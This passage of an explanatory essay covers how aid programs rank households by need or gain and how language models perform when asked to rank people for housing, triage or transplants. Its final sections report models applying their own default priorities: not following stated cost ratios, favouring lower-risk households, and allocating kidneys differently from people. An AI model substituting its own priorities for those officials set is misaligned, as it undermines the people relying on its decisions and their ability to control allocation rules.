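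Seymour and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model with the added assumption that neighboring areas tend to be similarly prosperous, so a comparison involving one subward also provides some information about those around it. They conclude that with this assumption the first two days of data collection could have been enough. The model can also estimate separate scores for different groups of judges, such as men and women, to show where their views of an area differ.

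Such place scores can't directly replace $a_v$. Adding the same number to every area's score leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so the scores show how poor areas are relative to one another but not how poor any of them is. Their unit also depends on how much the judges disagreed and is unrelated to the unit of the household scores, so a gap of one point between two subwards might correspond to two cows or to twenty. Putting the place and household scores on one scale requires an outside measurement, such as a consumption survey in a sample of areas. A program could use that survey to set each village's quota, as Niger did with its proxy formula, and use the community-trained weights to choose among households within the village.

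## Can a system learn who gains most and whose gains count more?

Proxy means tests and village meetings both rank households by how badly off they are. Neither ranking directly measures how much aid would change a person's life. A frail widow may eat better for a few months on a cash grant, while a slightly richer neighbor may use the same grant to restock a market stall and earn more for years.

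The change that a benefit causes in a recipient's life, compared with not receiving it, is called its treatment effect. A program that cares about treatment effects also needs welfare weights to decide whose gains count more. If $\Delta$ is a person's gain and $w$ the weight on it, a program with one grant should choose person A over person B when

$$w_A \Delta_A > w_B \Delta_B, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{w_A}{w_B} > \frac{\Delta_B}{\Delta_A}.$$

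Suppose the widow lives alone on $400 a year and the trader lives alone on $800. A grant would raise the widow's yearly consumption by $40 and the trader's by $60. The trader gains 1.5 times as much, so the widow should get the grant only if a dollar for her counts more than 1.5 times as much as a dollar for the trader. In the welfare formula that Aiken and colleagues used in Bangladesh, a person's weight is $c^{-\sigma}$, where $c$ is consumption. The trader consumes twice as much, so the widow's relative weight is $2^{\sigma}$, which exceeds 1.5 when $\sigma$ is above about 0.6. They set $\sigma$ to 3, which gives her a relative weight of 8, so she should get the grant.

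A survey can record a household's consumption but not its gain from a grant, because the household either gets the grant or doesn't, and nobody sees both outcomes. Researchers therefore have to give grants at random and compare similar households with and without them. A model trained on these comparisons learns average gains for types of household, and it needs far more data than a model that predicts consumption.

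### The poorest and the most affected in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) uses data from an unusually large experiment. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave cash to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages in western Kenya. Each household got about $1,000, worth $1,871 at local prices, in three payments over eight months. That was about three-quarters of what an average household spent in a year. The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households, both in villages that got the money and in villages that did not. Interviewers returned between 9 and 31 months after payments were due to start. A 2022 version of the paper describes the design in detail.

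The researchers used 16 traits of the kind found in a proxy means test, such as household size, widowhood and livestock. One model predicted how much a household would consume without the transfer, and the other predicted how much the transfer would add. The second was a causal forest, a collection of decision trees that split households into groups that gain different amounts, whereas ordinary trees would split them into groups with different consumption. To keep the models from fitting chance results, the researchers sorted each household using models trained only on other households and repeated the procedure 150 times.

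They then compared the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption per person with the half that had the largest predicted gains. Only 26 percent of the first group were also in the second, compared with the 50 percent expected if deprivation and gains were unrelated.

| | Most deprived half | Most affected half |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without the transfer, compared with average | 31% lower | 25% higher |
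| Gain in household consumption per year | $247 | $405 |
| Average household size | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Respondent is a widow | 36% | 12% |

Household size was by far the most important predictor of both deprivation and gains. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a large household can more easily spare someone for a risky but profitable venture. The households that gained most were also more likely to have been refused a loan in the past year, which suggests some had opportunities they couldn't finance.

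Dividing each group's average gain by its average household size reverses the order, with the most deprived gaining about $83 per member and the most affected about $67. A grant costs the same whatever the household's size, so the larger total gain still matters to a program that pays per household. But much of the conflict between helping the poorest and helping those who gain most comes from paying per household, and a program that paid per person would face a different choice.

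The evidence is stronger for the difference in deprivation than for the difference in gains. The most affected half gained $34 more in assets than the most deprived half, but the 95 percent interval includes zero, running from $58 less to $123 more. When an algorithm chose the household traits, the difference in consumption gains was $89, and its interval also included zero. Cash may also help people who don't receive it, since recipients spend it at their neighbors' shops. The researchers looked for households that gained more from this spending but found no reliable pattern.

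Ordinary regression, a less careful method, could have misled the program badly. The group with the highest predicted gains was predicted to gain $821 but actually gained $351, while the most deprived group under the same method gained $335. An official who trusted the regression would have passed over poorer households for a benefit that was almost entirely prediction error. Choosing the households with the highest predictions makes the problem worse because it also selects those whose gains the model has overestimated.

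### How much redistribution changes the choice

To find out which households a program should choose, the researchers needed welfare weights. They valued consumption with the function

$$W(y) = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha y}}{\alpha},$$

where $y$ is consumption per person. A small gain then has the weight $e^{-\alpha y}$, which falls as people get richer. At $\alpha = 0$ every dollar counts the same, and a higher $\alpha$ gives more priority to the poor. The second column below applies this formula to average consumption in the two halves, about $503 and $911. The last two columns show how many of the households in each half the program would choose if it could serve half of everyone.

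| $\alpha$ | Value of a dollar to the most deprived, relative to the most affected | Most deprived chosen | Most affected chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | about 450 | 96% | 29% |

Laboratory experiments in Nairobi on how people choose between gambles suggest a value of about 0.001. With that value, the program would choose somewhat more of the most affected households than of the most deprived. It would choose nearly all of the most deprived only if it valued their dollars more than twenty times as highly. Haushofer and colleagues therefore conclude that choosing by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive." The 2022 version made the stronger claim that it was generally unattractive even for a highly redistributive planner.

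A gamble shows how a person trades off their own good and bad luck, but a government may reasonably care more about inequality between people than a person does about their own risk. The form of the weights also affects who is chosen. With weights like those in the widow's example, the program would choose 53 percent of the most deprived at $\sigma = 2$ and 64 percent at $\sigma = 4$, so the value of 3 used in Bangladesh would give a share somewhere between. These weights match the example only approximately, because the researchers first shifted everyone's consumption by a constant to avoid negative values.

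Choosing recipients by their gains can also penalize people for disadvantages that aid is supposed to relieve. Widows and households with few working-age adults gained less in Kenya, perhaps because they had fewer opportunities to earn, so a model trained on gains would learn to give them lower priority. Haushofer and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that the poorest may need longer support, or other kinds of help alongside cash. They also note that an aid agency could give cash to those who gain most while a different program helps the poorest overcome what holds them back.

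### Why Niger found no conflict

In Niger, the poorest households by consumption also seemed to benefit most. Premand and Schnitzer found that the short-run effects on food security were largest among households selected with the proxy means test. On that measure, a program would not have had to give up gains to reach people with lower consumption.

One likely reason is the outcome being measured. Very poor families tend to spend extra money on food, so a measure of hunger can show large gains for them even if they don't start a business. The Kenyan data fit this explanation. An index of missed meals and similar hardships improved by about the same amount in both groups, 0.14 among the most deprived and 0.12 among the most affected. Total household spending on food, however, rose by $131 among the most affected and only $73 among the most deprived. The index covers experiences such as skipping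 meals, which don't add up across family members the way food spending does.

The form of payment may also matter. Niger's small monthly payments suited regular food purchases, whereas Kenya's large ones could buy an animal or a stock of goods. No experiment has compared the two forms while also varying who received them, so this remains a guess. Before a model could be trained to find the largest gains, someone would have to decide whether to measure gains in meals, total consumption or assets, and over how many months.

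### Working backward from a list to its values

If a list favors a group, its makers may believe that the group gains more, or they may value its gains more highly. Olken faced this problem with Indonesia's subsidized rice, because a village's choices revealed only the product of the expected gain and the weight placed on it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, separate the two by measuring the gains, then finding which weights would make the list sensible. The *Review of Economic Studies* has since accepted a version called *What Do Policies Value?*, but the figures here come from the 2022 preprint.

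Suppose a program gives two groups equal priority, although a transfer raises consumption by 20 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second. If the program is trying to do the most good, it must value the first group's gains half as much as the second's. If the first group has higher priority, the program could value its gains less than the second's, equally or more, depending on how much more the first group gains.

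The full method starts with an experiment, from which a causal forest predicts each household's gain on several outcomes. The next step is to write the value of helping household $i$ as

$$\Delta S_i = \mu(x_i)\left(\Delta v_{i0} + \sum_{j>0}\lambda_j\,\Delta v_{ij} + C\right).$$

Here $\mu(x_i)$ is the welfare weight on a household with traits $x_i$, and $\Delta v_{i0}$ is its gain in consumption. The other $\Delta v_{ij}$ are its gains in outcomes such as health, and each $\lambda_j$ is the value of such a gain relative to consumption. The constant $C$ is the value of including a household even if nothing measurable improves.

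The last step is to search for the values of $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $C$ that make the observed ranking most likely. The model treats the ranking as a series of choices. At each place in the order, the chance that household $i$ comes next is

$$\Pr(i \text{ is next}) = \frac{e^{\Delta S_i/s}}{\sum_{k} e^{\Delta S_k/s}},$$

where the sum covers every household that does not yet have a place, and $s$ says how much noise there is in the ranking. With only two households left, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use for reward models. A model fitted to community rankings learns a single score from a household's traits, whereas this one splits the score into a predicted gain and a weight.

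### The values behind Progresa

Mexico's Progresa program began in 1997 and paid poor families about $20 a month if their children attended school and the family visited a doctor regularly. It ranked households by a poverty score based on traits such as housing, occupation and language. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and had the other 186 wait until 2000, so researchers could measure the gains. Björkegren and colleagues studied 6,642 households that had both a child under six and one of school age.

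On average, the program raised consumption by about 14 percent, prevented 0.18 sick days per young child, and hardly changed school attendance. Indigenous households gained much more consumption than others. If the program had valued everyone's gains equally, this difference would have justified giving indigenous households more than four times the priority of otherwise similar households. The poverty score gave them only 47 percent higher priority, which is consistent with weighting indigenous households about 12 percent less than others.

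The same analysis implies a welfare weight that is 5.7 percent higher for each additional household member and 0.14 percent lower for each 1 percent of additional income. Even before these weights apply, an extra 10 pesos counts for more in a poor household, because the study measures consumption gains in percentages.

The results are not evidence of what officials wanted. The poverty score was built to predict which households had low incomes, and nobody could have known the program's effects before the experiment. The lower weight on indigenous families was probably an unintended result of choosing a label that ignored gains. Björkegren and colleagues therefore describe the weights as values "consistent with" the policy, and suggest that officials who dislike them could change the score.

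Other results show that the inference can be badly wrong when data are thin. The best estimate for health implied that preventing a child's sick day was as bad as losing 8 percent of a day's consumption. No official believes that, and the margin of error included a small positive value. In a 2021 survey, about 310 Mexican residents said preventing a sick day was worth 34 percent of a day's consumption.

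The method also assumes that the analyst has included everything the policy values. If Progresa's designers cared about women's independence and the program increased it, that benefit would wrongly appear in the estimates as a higher weight on certain families. Similarly, if officials favor an ethnic group but the data do not record ethnicity, the favoritism may appear as a preference for people with a certain income. When everyone gains about the same amount, the analyst can't separate weights from gains.

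Björkegren and colleagues note that their method can handle lists from group deliberation, so researchers could study whether a village favors widows because it thinks they gain more from aid or because it cares more about them. But the researchers would need to know how aid affects both the households the village chose and those it left out. That means giving aid at random to households in both groups, which the people running a real program may be unwilling to do.

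The calculation also works in reverse, from stated values to a list of recipients. If only schooling had counted, Progresa would have favored smaller and richer families, and missed school days would have fallen from 0.168 to 0.140 a month per child. Counting only health would have cut sick days from 0.637 to 0.567. Each list would have been the best for its purpose, but they would have favored quite different people.

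### When the label is cost instead of illness

A label can hide value judgments that nobody has checked, as happened in an American health program. Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had worse access to care.

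The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups, so testing it against cost, its training label, would not have revealed the problem. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent using the same patients and hospital data.

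Even a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients the nurses could help most. Some very sick people may gain little from an extra phone call, while others may avoid a hospital stay because of it. Agencies use predicted risk to allocate humanitarian aid, services for homeless people and support for struggling students, but few studies have checked whether the people at greatest risk gain the most.

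### When a larger program beats a better ranking

Any improvement to a ranking costs money that could have gone to recipients. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give a rule for deciding when it is worth paying. Let $V$ be the good that a program does when it uses its data as well as possible, $\alpha$ the share of households it pays, and $d$ the share it has surveyed. At the best division of the budget,

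$$\frac{\partial V/\partial \alpha}{\partial V/\partial d} = \frac{\text{cost of paying one more household}}{\text{cost of surveying one more household}}.$$

In the simulated Ethiopian program, a transfer costs $100 and a survey costs $13, so a transfer costs about 7.7 times as much as a survey. If paying another 1 percent of households does more than 7.7 times as much good as surveying another 1 percent, the program should survey less and pay more people. If it does less, the program should survey more households.

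The value of more data depends on the program's goal, which is why the simulated program needed more data once poorer recipients counted for more. If the goal is only to reach as many poor people as possible, a family just below the poverty line counts as much as a starving one, so even a rough ranking can fill a small number of places with people below the line. If the program gives the very poor and the nearly poor different weights, telling them apart becomes valuable, and much of a small budget should go to surveys.

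In simulations that fixed data collection at 20 percent of households, small budgets did the most good when spent on large transfers to a few people. Above a certain budget, the best plan switched abruptly to smaller transfers for many. This abrupt switch disappeared when the planner could also adjust how much data to collect. All of these simulations assume that a $100 transfer adds $100 to any recipient's consumption, so they can't show whether it would be worth paying for an experiment to learn who gains more.

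The researchers found a different pattern in Germany, where employment offices could use a model to identify job seekers at risk of being unemployed for more than a year. They simulated such a system with a 2 percent sample of the country's labor records, adding one kind of information at a time. A person's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the benefit, while employment histories, demographic details and other records added little. If each kind of information cost as much as helping another 5 percent of job seekers, the agency should buy the most useful records first and then spend its money on helping more people. This system is also trained to predict risk, and a person who is likely to stay unemployed may not be someone a caseworker can help find a job.

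### Setting payments from uncertain predictions

Most of these programs give every chosen household the same amount, but a formula could also set the size of each payment. The usual formula treats predicted income as exact and pays the most to the households that seem furthest below the poverty line. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, proves that this "plug-in" rule is inadmissible if prediction errors follow a bell curve and incomes lie within some range, meaning that another rule with the same budget does at least as well whatever people's true incomes are, and better in some cases. Yamin judges a rule by the squared distance between each household's income after the transfer and the poverty line, so overpaying and underpaying both count as errors.

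Many of the households with the lowest predictions have predictions that are too low by chance. Yamin's alternative pulls uncertain predictions toward what is typical of other households before dividing the money. In a simplified version, suppose the poverty line is $100 a month and incomes follow a bell curve with an average of $80 and a standard deviation of $15. Two households must share $50.

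| | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted income | $40 | $30 |
| Standard error of the prediction | $5 | $20 |
| Plug-in payment | $20 | $30 |
| Income after adjusting for uncertainty | $44 | $62 |
| Payment after adjustment | $34 | $16 |

The plug-in rule gives household B more because B's predicted income is lower. But that prediction is so unreliable that B is probably better off than A. A's adjusted estimate puts 90 percent of the weight on its own prediction and the rest on the average, while B's puts only 36 percent on its own prediction. Both rules divide the money so that the two households have equal estimated incomes after the transfer.

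In practice, the true distribution of incomes is unknown, so Yamin estimates it from the predictions. In simulations with surveys from nine African countries, this rule reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the plug-in rule with the same budget. It also matched the plug-in rule's reduction in the average poverty gap with 6.7 percent less money. On Yamin's measure, the plug-in rule got 14.6 percent of the way to what perfect information would achieve, and the new rule got 24.5 percent of the way. Keeping the plug-in rule but replacing the regression with a more flexible machine learning model got 20.7 percent of the way, so in these simulations changing how the predictions were used helped more than improving the predictor.

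Some of that advantage depends on counting overpayment as a harm. Yamin also tested a version that counts only the remaining poverty, and it performed almost identically in seven of the nine countries. In Ethiopia and Mali, it spent money that the first version had held back to avoid overpaying. Both versions assume that a transfer's effect equals its amount, so they ignore the differences in gains that the Kenyan study tried to measure.

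The adjustment also accounts only for uncertainty about the average income of households with the same traits, which is what the standard error measures. It doesn't account for how much those households differ from one another, so the sick van driver's family would still get the same payment as the healthy driver's.

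## What do language models do when asked to rank people by need?

A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Neither kind of training teaches it to reproduce surveyed consumption or a village's ranking. An official can still give it the details of two families and ask which should get help first. The model will usually name one, but "first" could mean the poorer family, the one that would gain more or the one that has waited longer. Its answers to many such questions add up to a ranking, but nobody has specified what that ranking should measure.

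The most direct evidence comes from homeless services in the United States, where a questionnaire score works much like a proxy formula. Caseworkers take the place of the neighbors, since they know things about their clients that the questionnaire leaves out.

### A score from a seven-minute interview

The federal housing department requires communities that take its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and prioritize the most vulnerable. Many have used the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). The form for single adults, OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), usually takes less than seven minutes and gives a score from 0 to 17.

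| Part | Points | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | Being 60 or older |
| Housing history | 2 | Sleeping outdoors; a year of homelessness or four episodes in three years |
| Risks | 4 | Four emergency contacts in six months; violence or self-harm; legal trouble; exploitation |
| Daily life | 4 | Debts or no income; no fulfilling activities; trouble with self-care; homelessness caused by a broken relationship |
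| Health | 6 | Physical illness; substance use; mental illness; all three together; medication problems; abuse or trauma |

People who score 0 to 3 get no housing offer. Those who score 4 to 7 are assessed for temporary rent assistance, and those who score 8 or more are assessed for permanent supportive housing, which combines a lasting subsidy with support services.

Unlike the weights in a proxy means test, these points do not come from a regression on a measured outcome. Someone who went to the emergency room four times in six months gets one point, the same as someone who went forty times. Someone with a physical illness, an addiction and a mental illness gets four points, one for each condition and one more for having all three. A person who declines to talk about drinking or mental illness gets no points for them.

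*Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns* (Petry, Hill and colleagues, 2021) reviews criticisms of the tool. Among 197 chronically homeless adults in North Carolina, answers to its questions matched established measures of trauma, health and substance use only weakly. In a Midwestern community, people assessed more than once often got inconsistent scores. The researchers suspected poor training, embarrassing questions, or staff who misreported scores to get their clients housed. In four other communities, people of color were 32 percent less likely than white people to get a high score.

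The score does contain some information about risk. In 16 communities, Petry and colleagues found that single adults with higher scores were more likely to become homeless again within a year, whatever kind of housing they had moved into. Los Angeles once used the scores to order its queue, but after concerns about racial bias and accuracy, it now uses them only to decide who is eligible, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025).

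Caseworkers' choices can differ from the score. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) examined choices made when no formula assigned services and found that caseworkers sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from it. Their judgment, like a Malawian chief's choice of who gets fertilizer, may therefore reflect both need and expected benefit.

### Two small models rank the households of St. Louis

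*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on two tasks with data from St. Louis. The first task used ten pairs of households from an earlier experiment, in which 458 online workers chose which household in each pair should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term program, and which should get emergency shelter. Eight models, none of them recent, made the same choices ten times each. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions of GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

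In one version of the task, the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again. Seven of the eight models favored the lower-risk household, although American policy puts the most vulnerable first. The eighth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favored the higher-risk household in 94 percent of its choices. The prompt did not mention the policy.

When given household details instead of predictions, each model usually made the same choice if shown the same pair again, but it favored the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others. The online workers' choices were similarly mixed. Those workers were not caseworkers, so the resemblance is not evidence that the models judge as professionals do.

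The second task was to rank whole waiting lists, using questionnaires from 2021 to 2024. To protect people's privacy, the researchers ran the models on their own computers, which limited the test to two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model compared a random 40 percent of all possible pairs, or about 21,000 pairs for the 325 single adults. The researchers then turned these choices into a ranking with a method called Rank Centrality. It simulates repeated moves from one household to another that the model put ahead of it, and the households where the simulation spends the most time rank highest.

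They ran the whole procedure twice with each model and compared the results by rank correlation.

| Group | Llama, between runs | DeepSeek, between runs | Llama's two runs with VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek's two runs with VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

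A household near the top of the list in one run could easily be in the middle in the next. The answers that affected a household's rank also changed between runs. Living in a car slightly raised a single adult's position in one of Llama's first two rankings and slightly lowered it in the other.

Random variation lowers a ranking's agreement with everything else, but it can't explain all of the disagreement with the VI-SPDAT. If two runs correlate at $r$ and differ only by random noise, either one can correlate with another ordering at no more than about

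$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r}.$$

For DeepSeek and the single adults, that limit is $\sqrt{0.48}$, about 0.69. The actual correlations were 0.12 and 0.07, although the model was given the same answers used to calculate the score. Llama's correlations were all negative, whereas pure noise would produce correlations around zero.

The wording of the prompt may partly explain the disagreement with the VI-SPDAT. The prompt mentioned household need and limited resources, then asked which household to prioritize for transitional housing. It did not define need or ask who was most vulnerable. A model could defensibly pick the households likely to do best in the program, and its choices would still differ from the VI-SPDAT's.

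Pokharel and colleagues also checked how well each ranking predicted who actually received intensive housing help. They measured the chance that a ranking puts a randomly chosen recipient above a randomly chosen non-recipient, so a coin flip scores 0.5. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored about 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models did much better than a coin flip.

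This is a weak test of agreement with caseworkers, because a household's chances also depended on which homes were available that week. It also favors the VI-SPDAT, because caseworkers were supposed to consult it. Llama scored 0.62 even though its ranking had a slight negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT score. Its ranking may reflect something that caseworkers noticed and the VI-SPDAT doesn't capture, but only 68 single adults received housing, which is too few to tell.

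Case files are an incomplete record of caseworkers' judgment. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language tools on the notes of a Canadian child welfare agency. The tools could follow a case's progress, but they missed cases that called for a worker's discretion, which were the ones workers most wanted help with. Agency rules and provincial policy shape what workers write down, so a model trained on these notes learns partly from those rules.

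### Choices that go in circles

Suppose a shelter has one free room and three applicants, Ana, Ben and Carla. A model ranks Ana ahead of Ben and Ben ahead of Carla. If its choices are transitive, it must also rank Ana ahead of Carla. If it ranks Carla ahead of Ana, its choices form a cycle, and whoever gets the room, the model has ranked someone else higher.

Staff could have the model compare two applicants and then compare the winner with the third. If they start with Ana and Ben, Carla gets the room. If they start with Ben and Carla, Ana gets it, and if they start with Ana and Carla, Ben does. The result depends on the order of the comparisons, so the model's choices don't give staff a priority order they could defend to the two people turned away.

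Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count these circles with a measure from 1940, the coefficient of consistency:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of circular triples and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. A judge with no circular triples scores 1. A judge who decides each comparison in a long list by coin flip makes about a quarter of all triples circular, which is close to the maximum, and so scores about 0.

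A second measure, Kendall's tau, compares two complete runs by taking the share of pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. The team applied both measures to the St. Louis households and to 500 patients from a Boston emergency department, again with small models: Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, and Qwen 2.5 7B. In each cell below, the first number is the coefficient of consistency and the second is tau.

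| Group | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.82, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.93 |
| Young people | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.92 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.82, 0.90 |

Qwen's 0.79 for families means that about one triple in 19 was circular. For Llama and the young people, about one triple in 48 was circular.

These figures are very different from the earlier ones, although both studies used Llama 3 8B and the St. Louis questionnaires. Llama's two rankings of the families had a correlation of 0.13 in 2025 and a tau of 0.88 in 2026. Tau usually gives lower numbers than the earlier measure, so the change of measure can't explain the improvement. The researchers had rewritten the prompt several times to make the answers more consistent. In the final version, they defined vulnerability, asked for a short reason and allowed ties, and they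 used a second model to extract the decision from each answer. The two studies don't show which change mattered most, but they do show that even this small model can rank families more consistently than it did in *Street-Level AI*.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Qwen had the most circles in all three groups in the table, but its tau was the highest for families and at least matched the other models' in the remaining two. A model that puts Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carla and Carla ahead of Ana every time is perfectly repeatable but always circular. More comparisons make the final list more stable from run to run but do not remove the circles. In a simulation with 30 people, raising the share of pairs compared from 20 to 100 percent raised tau from about 0.55 to 1, while the coefficient of consistency stayed at about 0.86.

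Pokharel and colleagues also conclude that language models make a different kind of mistake from the one in their theoretical model, but their test does not support this. In that model, circular triples become rarer as a list grows, because each new person extends the range of need and most pairs become easy to tell apart. In the real data, the share of circular triples stayed the same at every list length. But the researchers made the shorter lists by drawing households at random from the full one, and a random sample has, on average, the same share of circular triples as the full list, whoever made the choices.

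Neither measure shows whether a ranking is right, since a model that always put one ethnic group last could score 1 on both. The models were also instructed to favor the household more likely to need homeless services again within two years despite receiving help. That household may be the one the program helps least.

### Newer models in emergency departments

Tests of newer models come mostly from emergency medicine, where triage nurses or doctors rate each patient's urgency from 1 (immediate) to 5. Researchers usually measure agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

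The results vary widely. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, which used real records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital, the best models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored about 0.47. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.60 in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026). In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, GPT-5.2 scored 0.90 on 50 synthetic cases, and two experienced nurses scored 0.83 and 0.84.

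Differences in the test material probably explain much of this spread, since invented cases can be clearer than hurried hospital notes. How the information arrives also matters. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) gave models simulated nurse-patient conversations a little at a time. On 50 conversations, three clinicians waited for later turns and scored 0.89 to 0.93, while the best model scored 0.30. Caseworkers' interviews also reveal information gradually, so a model that does well on completed forms might do worse in an interview.

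*EQUITRIAGE* found that changing only the patient's gender changed the urgency rating in about 12 percent of cases for both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, more than the 5 percent the researchers had allowed for random variation. When DeepSeek's rating changed, it disadvantaged the woman about twice as often as the man.

None of these studies asked a model to rank families for cash aid, and a model that agrees with a nurse may not agree with a village. But they show that the near-random rankings of the two small models in St. Louis are a poor guide to what later models can do.

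### Able models with different priorities

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated a model's ability from its priorities by asking it, in separate conversations, how likely each patient was to need emergency care and what the patient should do. The models included GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The main test used 576 written cases, 64 of them emergencies.

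All the models ranked the patients well. The chance that a randomly chosen emergency got a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency was between 95 and 99 percent. But a probability does not settle whom to send to the hospital. Someone who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should send a patient when the probability $p$ of an emergency satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{missed emergency}}}.$$

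The probability of an emergency above which a visit is warranted is one in eleven if a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and ten in eleven if the reverse is true. The researchers compared each model's recommendations with its own probability estimates to infer the relative harm it implicitly assigned to the two errors. With no instructions, these ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious, and they varied with the model and how much reasoning it was allowed to do.

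An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent only 48 percent of emergencies to the hospital. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of that failure to a high threshold for referral, which avoids unnecessary hospital visits. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the service also missed more emergencies than expected for GPT-5-mini, reportedly its underlying model, at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers could not rerun the service itself.

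*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a study of kidney transplants, found a larger difference in priorities. It described two patients who needed the same kidney, one with a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. The study tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, some both with and without extended reasoning.

| | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
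|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit | 68% | 9% | 25% |

Most of the models nearly always chose to allocate the kidney at random. Models and people held patients about equally responsible for such habits, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But the models rated it much more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people.

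Extended reasoning, which might have corrected careless answers, did not bring the models' choices closer to people's. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models consistently apply a different principle. That principle could be the better one, since ethicists disagree about whether past behavior should count, and the people surveyed were mainly Western and educated. Not every model followed it, and Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit. A hospital that switched models could therefore change its allocation rule without knowing it.

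Officials can state a priority instead of accepting a model's default. When Yamin and colleagues told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than a false alarm, the more capable ones generally adjusted in the right direction. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely, while the Claude models adjusted less than instructed, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning barely changed.

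Stating a cost ratio would help less in an aid program with a quota, because the ratio changes only the cutoff, which the quota has already fixed, and not the order of families. Officials would have to tell the model whether to estimate each family's consumption, its place in the neighbors' ranking or its gain from the money.
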